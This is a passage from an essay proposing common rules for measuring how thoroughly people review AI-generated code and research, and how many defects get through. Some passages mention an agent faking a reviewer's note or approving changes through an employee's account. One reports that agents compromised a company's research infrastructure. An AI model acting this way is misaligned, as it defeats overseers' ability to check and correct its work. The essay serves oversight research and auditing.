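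| 5. Independent audit | Came from outside the team and examined the output in detail against a written plan | The plan, findings and working papers, detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the work |

Level 1 means that no record shows anyone read the output, though someone may have. The levels would therefore understate some reviews at first, but a log and a two-sentence note would fix that. Neither proves that a person read the output, and an agent could write the note. To ensure that a person at least took part, a company could ask reviewers to confirm each review by touching a physical security key. Access to Manji's account would then not have been enough for an agent to approve changes at Bashi AI.

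The levels also need rules for awkward cases. A review should count only for the version the person examined, so if an agent rewrites a third of a change after a full reading, the change drops to level 2 until someone reads the new lines. Reading only an AI-written summary should count as level 1, because the reviewer hasn't seen the output. The person who prompted the agent should have a separate entry from any second reviewer, so that readers can decide whether the prompter counts as a reviewer.

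Each review at level 2 or above would also carry one of three marks for AI assistance: "no AI", "AI after" or "AI first". "AI after" would mean reviewers recorded their own findings before they saw the AI system's. The order matters because, in Tufano's experiment, developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly looked where it had commented. A company that recorded "full reading, AI first" separately from "full reading, no AI" could find out whether the two kinds of review catch different shares of defects.

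### The defect record

Three of the six fields in this record come from Metric #9:

| Field | What the company records | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Bug, error, security flaw, wrong setting or other problem of quality | Chan and colleagues |
| Severity | Severe if it loses data, exposes a system or changes a research or release decision; moderate if someone has to correct a wrong result; otherwise minor | Field from Chan and colleagues; grades are an illustration |
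| Stage of discovery | During review, after review but before production, or after production | Chan and colleagues |
| Observation window | 90 days from acceptance | Illustration |
| Origin | AI, human, mixed or unknown, for the lines that caused the defect | Labels from Cursor; their use for defects is an illustration |
| Decision | Who classified the defect, and whether they disagreed | Illustration |

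One cause would count as one defect, even if it made the program fail a thousand times. A defect would count whether engineers rolled back the change or fixed it with another one. The company would also track every change for a full 90 days. For changes accepted from January to March, the last window closes on 29 June, so the company couldn't publish final figures before then.

Two people who neither wrote nor reviewed the output would classify each defect independently, without knowing whether AI had written the code. If they disagreed, someone from outside the company would decide and add the case to a casebook that all participating companies follow. California's disengagement reports lacked a similar process. The companies would also publish how often the two people agreed and their kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance.

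### Separate rules for code, analyses and papers

For code, acceptance means merging. Merged code has a defect if it breaks a requirement that existed when it was merged, opens a security hole or damages something that used to work. A later change to the requirements doesn't make it defective. Companies would count poor style and missing documentation separately, because these can dominate the count. In METR's 2025 trial, the four AI-written changes that passed their tests had a defect rate of 25% if such problems were excluded and 100% if they were included.

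A data analysis isn't merged, so it would count as accepted when somebody first uses it for a decision. It has a defect if correcting an error would change the conclusion or move a reported number outside its stated margin of error. Suppose an agent reports that one training method beats another by 4 points, give or take 2, but has left out three failed runs. If including them cuts the lead to 1 point, the omission is a defect. A missing comparison would count as a defect only if the team had promised it in a plan written beforehand, since researchers can reasonably disagree about which comparisons are worth making. Level 4 would require a second person to reproduce the figures from the raw data, preferably with their own code, because rerunning the agent's script could repeat its mistake.

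For scientific papers, it makes sense to count claims. The researchers would list a paper's main claims before releasing it, and a defect would be an error in the data, code, proof or citations that leaves one of those claims unsupported. Disagreement about a result's importance would not count. If reviewers couldn't agree on whether a claim still stood, the company would list it as disputed. A 90-day window is too short for papers, so the company would report again after two years. If reproducing a result would require retraining a large model, reviewers could reproduce the analysis from saved outputs and record that they hadn't repeated the training.

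Chan and colleagues also include logs of how a training run was monitored. Companies could apply the rules for analyses to these logs and count each missed alarm as a defect. They should never add together the totals for different kinds of output, because readers can learn very little from a figure of "27 defects" that combines 24 faults in code with three unsupported claims.

### Labelling AI-written work

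Engineers can look up which change last touched a line of code, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that the usual tools don't show whether a person, an AI system or both made that change. In January 2026, Cursor published a draft format for recording this. When an agent writes code, the coding tool records the version of the code, the file, the range of lines and one of four labels: human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code.

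An engineer can find out who wrote line 50 by looking up the version in which that line last changed, opening that version's record, and finding the range that contains the line. The record can also store a short code calculated from the range's text, which helps a tool recognise the lines after somebody moves them. If an agent writes a script that generates code, Cursor recommends attributing the generated code to the agent too.

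"Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI system edited. The draft doesn't state how much editing makes code mixed. Since labels apply to ranges of lines, one company might relabel a 40-line range as mixed because an engineer renamed a variable, while another might leave it as AI. The simplest remedy is to publish all four shares. If a change has 70 AI lines, 10 human, 15 mixed and 5 unknown, a company that published only the AI share could report anything from 70% to 90%, depending on how it counted the mixed and unknown lines.

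A company also has to decide which changes belong in a report on AI-generated work. For example, it could include any change with at least one AI or mixed line and count changes of unknown origin separately. Each defect would take the label of the lines that caused it or, if the cause is a missing check, the label of the code that should have contained the check.

Cursor's draft doesn't specify where to store the records or what should happen to them when a team combines or rewrites its history of changes, which is when existing AI markers often disappear. The label is optional, so a record can list lines without showing who wrote them. The draft's sample records have a version number, 0.1.0, that its own format doesn't allow. Cursor also excludes judging code quality from the draft's aims, so a company would have to link the labels to its defect records itself.

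Other developers have shown some interest. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the format's supporters. In April, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams that need to trace such changes, and rated the format "Assess", its category for ideas worth exploring.

Two related projects record more of what an agent does. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that combines the authorship of each file with a record of the session that produced it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes a specification for a tamper-resistant record of an agent's activity. These could help auditors establish what an agent did, but not whether a person read the result.

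### Time tracking and permission lists

Two other metrics from the same paper would help readers judge whether reported review levels are plausible. For Metric #8, software, possibly using AI, would sort activity on researchers' screens into categories. Chan and colleagues count reviewing AI-generated outputs separately from prompting agents and debugging their behaviour. A company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each category.

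Suppose ten engineers spend an average of five hours a week reviewing, and their company reports that they read 600 changes in full that week. That leaves five minutes per change. If the average change has 500 lines, the engineers would have had to read 100 lines a minute, so many of those readings were probably glances. This calculation requires the mean review time, because the total can't be worked out from the median. If two engineers did nearly all the reviewing, the median could be close to zero.

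Review time can show that a claim is implausible, but it can't confirm that a claim is true, since people can spend an hour on a change and still miss its worst fault. Chan and colleagues also warn that the software would miss mental effort and any thinking done away from the computer. Review time might also fall because the company changed its priorities, even if automation stayed the same.

Metric #14 is a list of what AI systems may do and how much human review or approval each action needs. The actions could include modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each action, the company would report the default rule and any notable exceptions.

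A permission list would help readers interpret outputs at level 0. A thousand unreviewed corrections to documentation follow company policy if agents are allowed to merge them without review, but even ten unreviewed changes to the training code are a problem if the rules require a person to review every one. Readers could also use the review records to check whether the company keeps to its list, because, as Chan and colleagues note, a company may grant exceptions easily. They also point out that broad permissions are less worrying if the AI system is much more reliable than people, which readers can't judge from the list alone.

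### The table for companies A and B

The invented companies A and B could now report their figures in the same form. The table covers changes containing AI or mixed lines that each company accepted from January to March. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, and show which underlying rates plausibly fit the counts.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
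| Completed tasks behind them | 500 | 500 |
| Changes marked risky before review | 200 | 200 |
| Lines by origin: AI / human / mixed / unknown | 74% / 9% / 13% / 4% | 81% / 6% / 10% / 3% |
| Changes by second person's review level | 1,000 at level 3 | 1,000 at level 2 |
| Reviews marked "AI first" | 300 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Defects found in review | 70 | 20 |
| Escaped defects found within 90 days | 24, of which 5 severe | 64, of which 13 severe |
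| Escapes per 100 changes | 2.4 (1.6–3.5) | 6.4 (5.0–8.1) |
| Median days until an escape came to light | 12 | 10 |
| Random sample re-reviewed by a joint outside team | 400 changes | 400 changes |
| Sampled changes in which the team found a defect | 9, or 2.3% (1.2–4.2%) | 24, or 6.0% (4.1–8.8%) |
| Known escapes in the sample that the team also found | 8 of 10 | 19 of 26 |
| Agreement between defect classifiers (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.64 |
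| Changes in method | None | Old rule (rollbacks within 14 days) would give 20 escapes |

With the same 90-day window, A reports 24 escapes and B reports 64, so the companies appear in the correct order. Both still have 100% review coverage, but readers can now see that B's engineers only glanced at the changes.

The sample is needed because two companies can follow the same rules but put different effort into searching for defects. After the window closes, the outside team picks 400 changes at random from each company and audits the versions the company accepted, without knowing which defects have already surfaced. Across both companies, it finds 27 of the 36 known escapes, or 75%. If it also finds 75% of the hidden ones, the 9 defects it found in A's sample imply a total of about 12 (3% of changes), and the 24 in B's imply about 32 (8%). These estimates match the true rates only because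 the example was built that way. In real code, defects that surface by themselves are probably easier to find than the rest, so the estimates would tend to be too low.

Even 400 changes per company is not a large sample when defects are rare. With 200 each, the difference between A and B could plausibly be due to chance. A has only about six severe escapes per 1,000 changes, so a sample of 400 would contain two or three, too few to compare severe defects. Companies with different shares of risky work would also need separate tables for risky and routine changes.

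### Objections to a common convention

Companies could game almost every line. If A split each change in two, its escape rate would fall from 2.4 to 1.2 per 100 changes with no improvement in the code. Its rate per 100 completed tasks would stay at 4.8, which is why the table includes tasks, but a company could define those more narrowly too. A company could also stop looking for defects. If B noticed only 4 of its 80 escapes, it would report 0.4 per 100 changes and appear better than A. But the outside team would still find defects in about 24 of the 400 sampled changes, and B would have known about only one or two of them. The sample is the best protection against gaming, provided the company doesn't choose the changes or the auditors.

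Reviewers are already short of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on Anthropic's development as Claude generates more code. Notes, logs and defect records would add to reviewers' work, but the tools could log review levels automatically. The size of the audit sample depends on the precision readers need and hardly at all on how much the company produces. Auditing 400 changes at an hour each takes 400 hours, less than one person's working time in a quarter, whether the company merged 10,000 changes or a million. The notes for level 3 would take more time, because engineers would have to write one for every change the company wanted to count as fully read. A company could decide that these notes aren't worthwhile for routine changes and report those changes at level 2.

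Staff may object more strongly than managers. Software that monitors researchers' screens is intrusive, and a manager could easily use it to rank people. A company could limit tracking to the review tool, publish only figures for whole teams, and delete individual records once auditors had drawn their sample. These limits would remove some of Metric #8's detail but keep most of what a reader needs to check the review levels. A survey would be less intrusive still, but its answers need careful interpretation. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A company that used a survey should at least publish the questions, the number of respondents and the uncertainty.

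Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing these figures than to publishing many others. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment to withhold details that might speed up its rivals. An escape rate wouldn't help a competitor train a better model, although it might embarrass the company or hint at where its systems are vulnerable. Companies could handle redactions the same way as in that assessment, for which METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A cell marked "withheld", with an assessor's statement on whether the omission affects the comparison, is much better than a missing row.

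The hardest objection to answer is that AI companies change how they work faster than a convention can keep up. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. A report covering 90 days could therefore describe a way of working the company had already abandoned. Sudden interruptions can also make one quarter hard to compare with the one before. On 20 July, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and teams had to reorganise their work around new restrictions.

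Companies could publish provisional 30-day figures and replace them when the full window closes. When they changed a definition, they could report under both the old and new rules for one quarter, so readers could see how much of any jump came from the new definition. The levels refer to evidence about an output rather than to a particular tool, so they would still work if teams stopped using pull requests. The figures would still not be timely, so someone deciding whether to pause a training run next week would need other evidence.

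### A more modest alternative

Each company could instead publish its own definitions and keep to them, so that readers could follow its figures over time. A company could start next quarter without negotiating with competitors. This approach also suits Metric #9, which Chan and colleagues designed mainly to track changes over time. If B's rollbacks within 14 days rose from 20 to 35 per 1,000 changes under the same rules, its managers would have good reason to investigate, regardless of A's figures.

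Readers still couldn't compare the companies. A would publish 24 escapes and B would publish 20, and readers would know from the definitions that the two figures measure different things, but they couldn't convert one into the other. Even if B kept the same definition, its figure could rise because it had installed better monitoring, or fall because engineers had begun to fix problems without rolling back the change.

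Companies could publish their own series now and recalculate it once they agreed on common rules, if they kept the date, cause and severity of every defect they noticed and the date the code was accepted. B could have produced the 90-day figure from such records without collecting new data. The random sample is harder to add later, because an outside team would need the old code and enough of the surrounding system to run tests. A company that might want to add one would therefore need to preserve both.

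### Existing efforts at shared measurement

Some companies have already said they want common measures. OpenAI published its September figures partly to help the field "move toward shared standards of measurement", and believes AI companies should be required to track publicly how far AI is automating its own development. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other leading companies could measure the same things. Anthropic measures how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee what agents do, and how the company divides its computing power. Its oversight measure covers the actions agents take on Anthropic's systems, so it overlaps only partly with review of their finished work.

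Epoch AI hopes its list of research tasks will give companies a common vocabulary, for instance in the documents they publish with new models. A shared list would help them report on the same kinds of work, but they would still need shared review levels and defect rules.

METR could test a convention across companies, since it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also recommended that the US government measure how far the leading developers have automated their R&D. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be an obvious place for the companies to agree on definitions, but they would need outsiders to settle disputes. A small trial would be a sensible start. Before publishing any rates, two companies could run their own classifiers on the same 50 code changes and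 20 analyses and check how often the classifiers recorded the same defects.
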